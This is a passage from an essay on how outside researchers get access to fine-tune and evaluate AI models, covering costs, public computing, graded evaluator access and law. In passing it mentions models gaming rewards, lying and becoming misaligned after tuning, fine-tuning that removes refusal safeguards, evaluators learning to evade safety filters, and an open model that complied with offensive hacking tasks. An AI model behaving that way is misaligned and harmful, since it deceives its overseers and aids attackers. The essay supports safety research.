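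Tinker's owner, Thinking Machines, also has a stake in some of the findings. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a large open-weight model that users can tune on Tinker (Thinking Machines, *Inkling*, 2026). About six weeks later, its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, fifty times the largest grant in OpenAI's researcher access programme. The suggested topics include emergent misalignment, models that game their rewards, and safeguards that survive further training. If a recipient finds that Inkling easily becomes harmful, the result would embarrass the company that funded the research.

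This conflict is real, but researchers can work around it more easily than OpenAI's. Applicants can study other developers' models, and if the company rejected a proposal it found awkward, the researcher could buy the same training or do it elsewhere. Sceptics can download Inkling and check a suspiciously favourable result. The credits have the usual drawback that a group can spend them only on what Tinker supports.

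### The price of one study

The GPT-4o study priced in the first section ran 24 training runs of 1.8 million tokens each and then collected 5,000 short answers from each tuned model. The table shows what the same study would cost at Tinker's list prices, excluding storage and grading.

| Model | Weights | One training run | Whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $57.60 | $2,018 |
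| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | $26.24 | $944 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | $8.71 | $354 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | $2.70 | $91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.79 | $35 |
| GPT-4o, at OpenAI's August 2024 prices | Undisclosed | $45.00 | $1,463 |

The two most expensive open models always write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for that text too. If Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, that would add $3,000 to the cost of testing and bring the whole study to about $5,000. With Kimi K2.6, the researcher can switch the reasoning off.

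Even so, a small group can now tune a trillion-weight model for about a quarter of what it cost to tune GPT-4o in 2024, so cost is no longer a strong reason to prefer a closed model. Groups also don't need Tinker to run the untuned models, for example as graders. Together AI's *Pricing* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, less than half of what Tinker charges.

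### Public supercomputers

Several governments give researchers free computing time. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 as part of Britain's AI Research Resource, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and serves researchers in the UK. JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 of the same chips. Part of its time goes to applicants from the European Union and other countries in the EuroHPC supercomputing programme. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot has accepted proposals since 2024 from researchers and teachers at American universities and non-profits, among others. It pools time on government computers with donations from companies.

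These machines are easily large enough. Each of Isambard's chips has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so about 60 of them, roughly 1% of the machine, could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro at full size. The harder parts are getting access and knowing how to run the model. A scholar with three months can't spend two of them applying, and somebody still has to spread the model over 60 chips and keep it running. People without an eligible institution, or in a country without such a scheme, can't apply.

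A public agency sets its own conditions and can cut a scheme's budget or reject a proposal. But it seldom has a reason to care whether a particular company's model is found to be flawed, although a government promoting a national AI champion might. The donated part of the American pilot is different, because credits from OpenAI or Anthropic leave researchers dependent on a provider's closed models.

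For long projects at universities with their own engineers, public machines may well be the option least dependent on commercial providers. Tinker is more practical for a fellowship scholar, and a small model on a single rented chip is even more so.

### What open models cannot answer

None of these substitutes lets anyone retrain GPT-6, Claude or Gemini. Findings on open-weight models may carry over to them, but researchers have to assume that they do. Training on insecure code has affected GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B quite differently.

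An open model isn't a good substitute just because it is nearly as capable, either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation of GLM-5.2, which was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on security and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the evaluators' offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Alignment research is mostly about what models will and won't do, which can differ greatly between models with nearly equal abilities.

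Some questions about closed models become less pressing when customers can't fine-tune them. If no customer can train GPT-6 on insecure code, for example, it matters less what would happen if one did. But OpenAI still trains its models on code, advice and rewards of its own design, and a mistake in that training would affect everyone who uses them. Outsiders can prompt the finished model and look for signs of a mistake, but they need the provider's help to learn how different training would have changed it.

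### Graded access for evaluators

The usual proposal for giving that help safely is to give selected outsiders different levels of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. The middle level adds substantial information about the model and limited access to its internals, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens. At the highest, evaluators can see activations and gradients, fine-tune the model, and get comprehensive information about how the company built and tested it.

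The length of access matters as much as its depth. Charnock and colleagues, who treat more than 20 working days as the generous end of the range, note that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators could hardly complete a fine-tuning study with controls and several seeds in a week if they also had to learn the company's tools.

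Evaluators can sometimes make up for shallow access with more questions and more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks as auditors and varied each network's size, its access to the audited model's internals and the number of questions it could ask. More questions and a larger network helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but internal access was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped in the answer to a different question. In detecting lies by four open-weight language models, most of the benefit came from the first layer of internal access.

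The first two tests used tiny classifiers that the researchers had trained, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models. None of the tests let the auditor retrain anything. Asking a model more questions can't replace fine-tuning it in an experiment about what training does.

### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest towards making access an obligation. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues say the Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative processes", but does not define these terms. They match the three terms to their own three levels of access. On that reading, only the most demanding standard includes fine-tuning, and no clause plainly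 entitles evaluators to it.

The Code also asks signatories to give outside evaluators free access after a model's release, to publish the criteria for choosing them, and not to retaliate against those who follow its rules on testing and disclosure. Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar safe harbour. A university group could in principle apply, but the company would still pick the evaluators. The provision is also about severe risks such as weapons and loss of control, so a student who wanted to train a model on old bird names would have a hard time qualifying.

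American law offers less. California's SB 53 makes frontier developers report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues point out that its narrow definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. They also note that the investigators OpenAI invited afterwards couldn't query the main model involved. Federal audit requirements are still only proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill that will lapse if it isn't enacted before Congress's term ends on 3 January 2027.

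A duty to undergo audits would mainly help auditors. Ordinary researchers would need something like the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers vetted by a regulator, rather than by the company, request data from very large online platforms. No comparable right exists for prompting or fine-tuning an unreleased model.

### The cost to safeguards

A serious argument against such a right is that fine-tuning can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, whether or not the customer intends it. Thinking Machines, which sells fine-tuning, acknowledges that built-in safeguards may not survive later training and offers grants for finding ones that do.

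Deep access also creates risks even when the researcher is honest. Charnock and colleagues observe that an evaluator who can tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to get past them, and a thief could steal the evaluator's notes. They think companies can control most of these risks by letting evaluators work through an interface that never exposes the weights, limiting each person's access to what the job requires, and keeping records of what they do. These measures take staff time, which is one reason companies admit so few people.

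In its index of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute assesses how well each company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning. The measure is sensible, but a company can do well on it by not selling fine-tuning at all. Readers might then credit a company for the same decision that ended outside research on its models.

A closure provides less protection when people can get other capable models. Developers can't enforce safeguards on a model once people have downloaded it, and downloadable models are no longer weak. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Someone who wants a model that won't refuse harmful requests has little reason to pay OpenAI for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, pass the company's checks and leave a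 record of the purchase.

The safety argument is therefore strongest for the newest closed models, which can do things no open model can yet do, and it weakens as open models catch up. A provider could keep its latest model closed to tuning and offer tuning on a year-old one, with the screening of files and finished models that OpenAI already had. Researchers would get a former flagship with the company's real safety training, and attackers would gain little that they couldn't get by downloading an open model. OpenAI did something like this by accident in 2026 with GPT-4.1.
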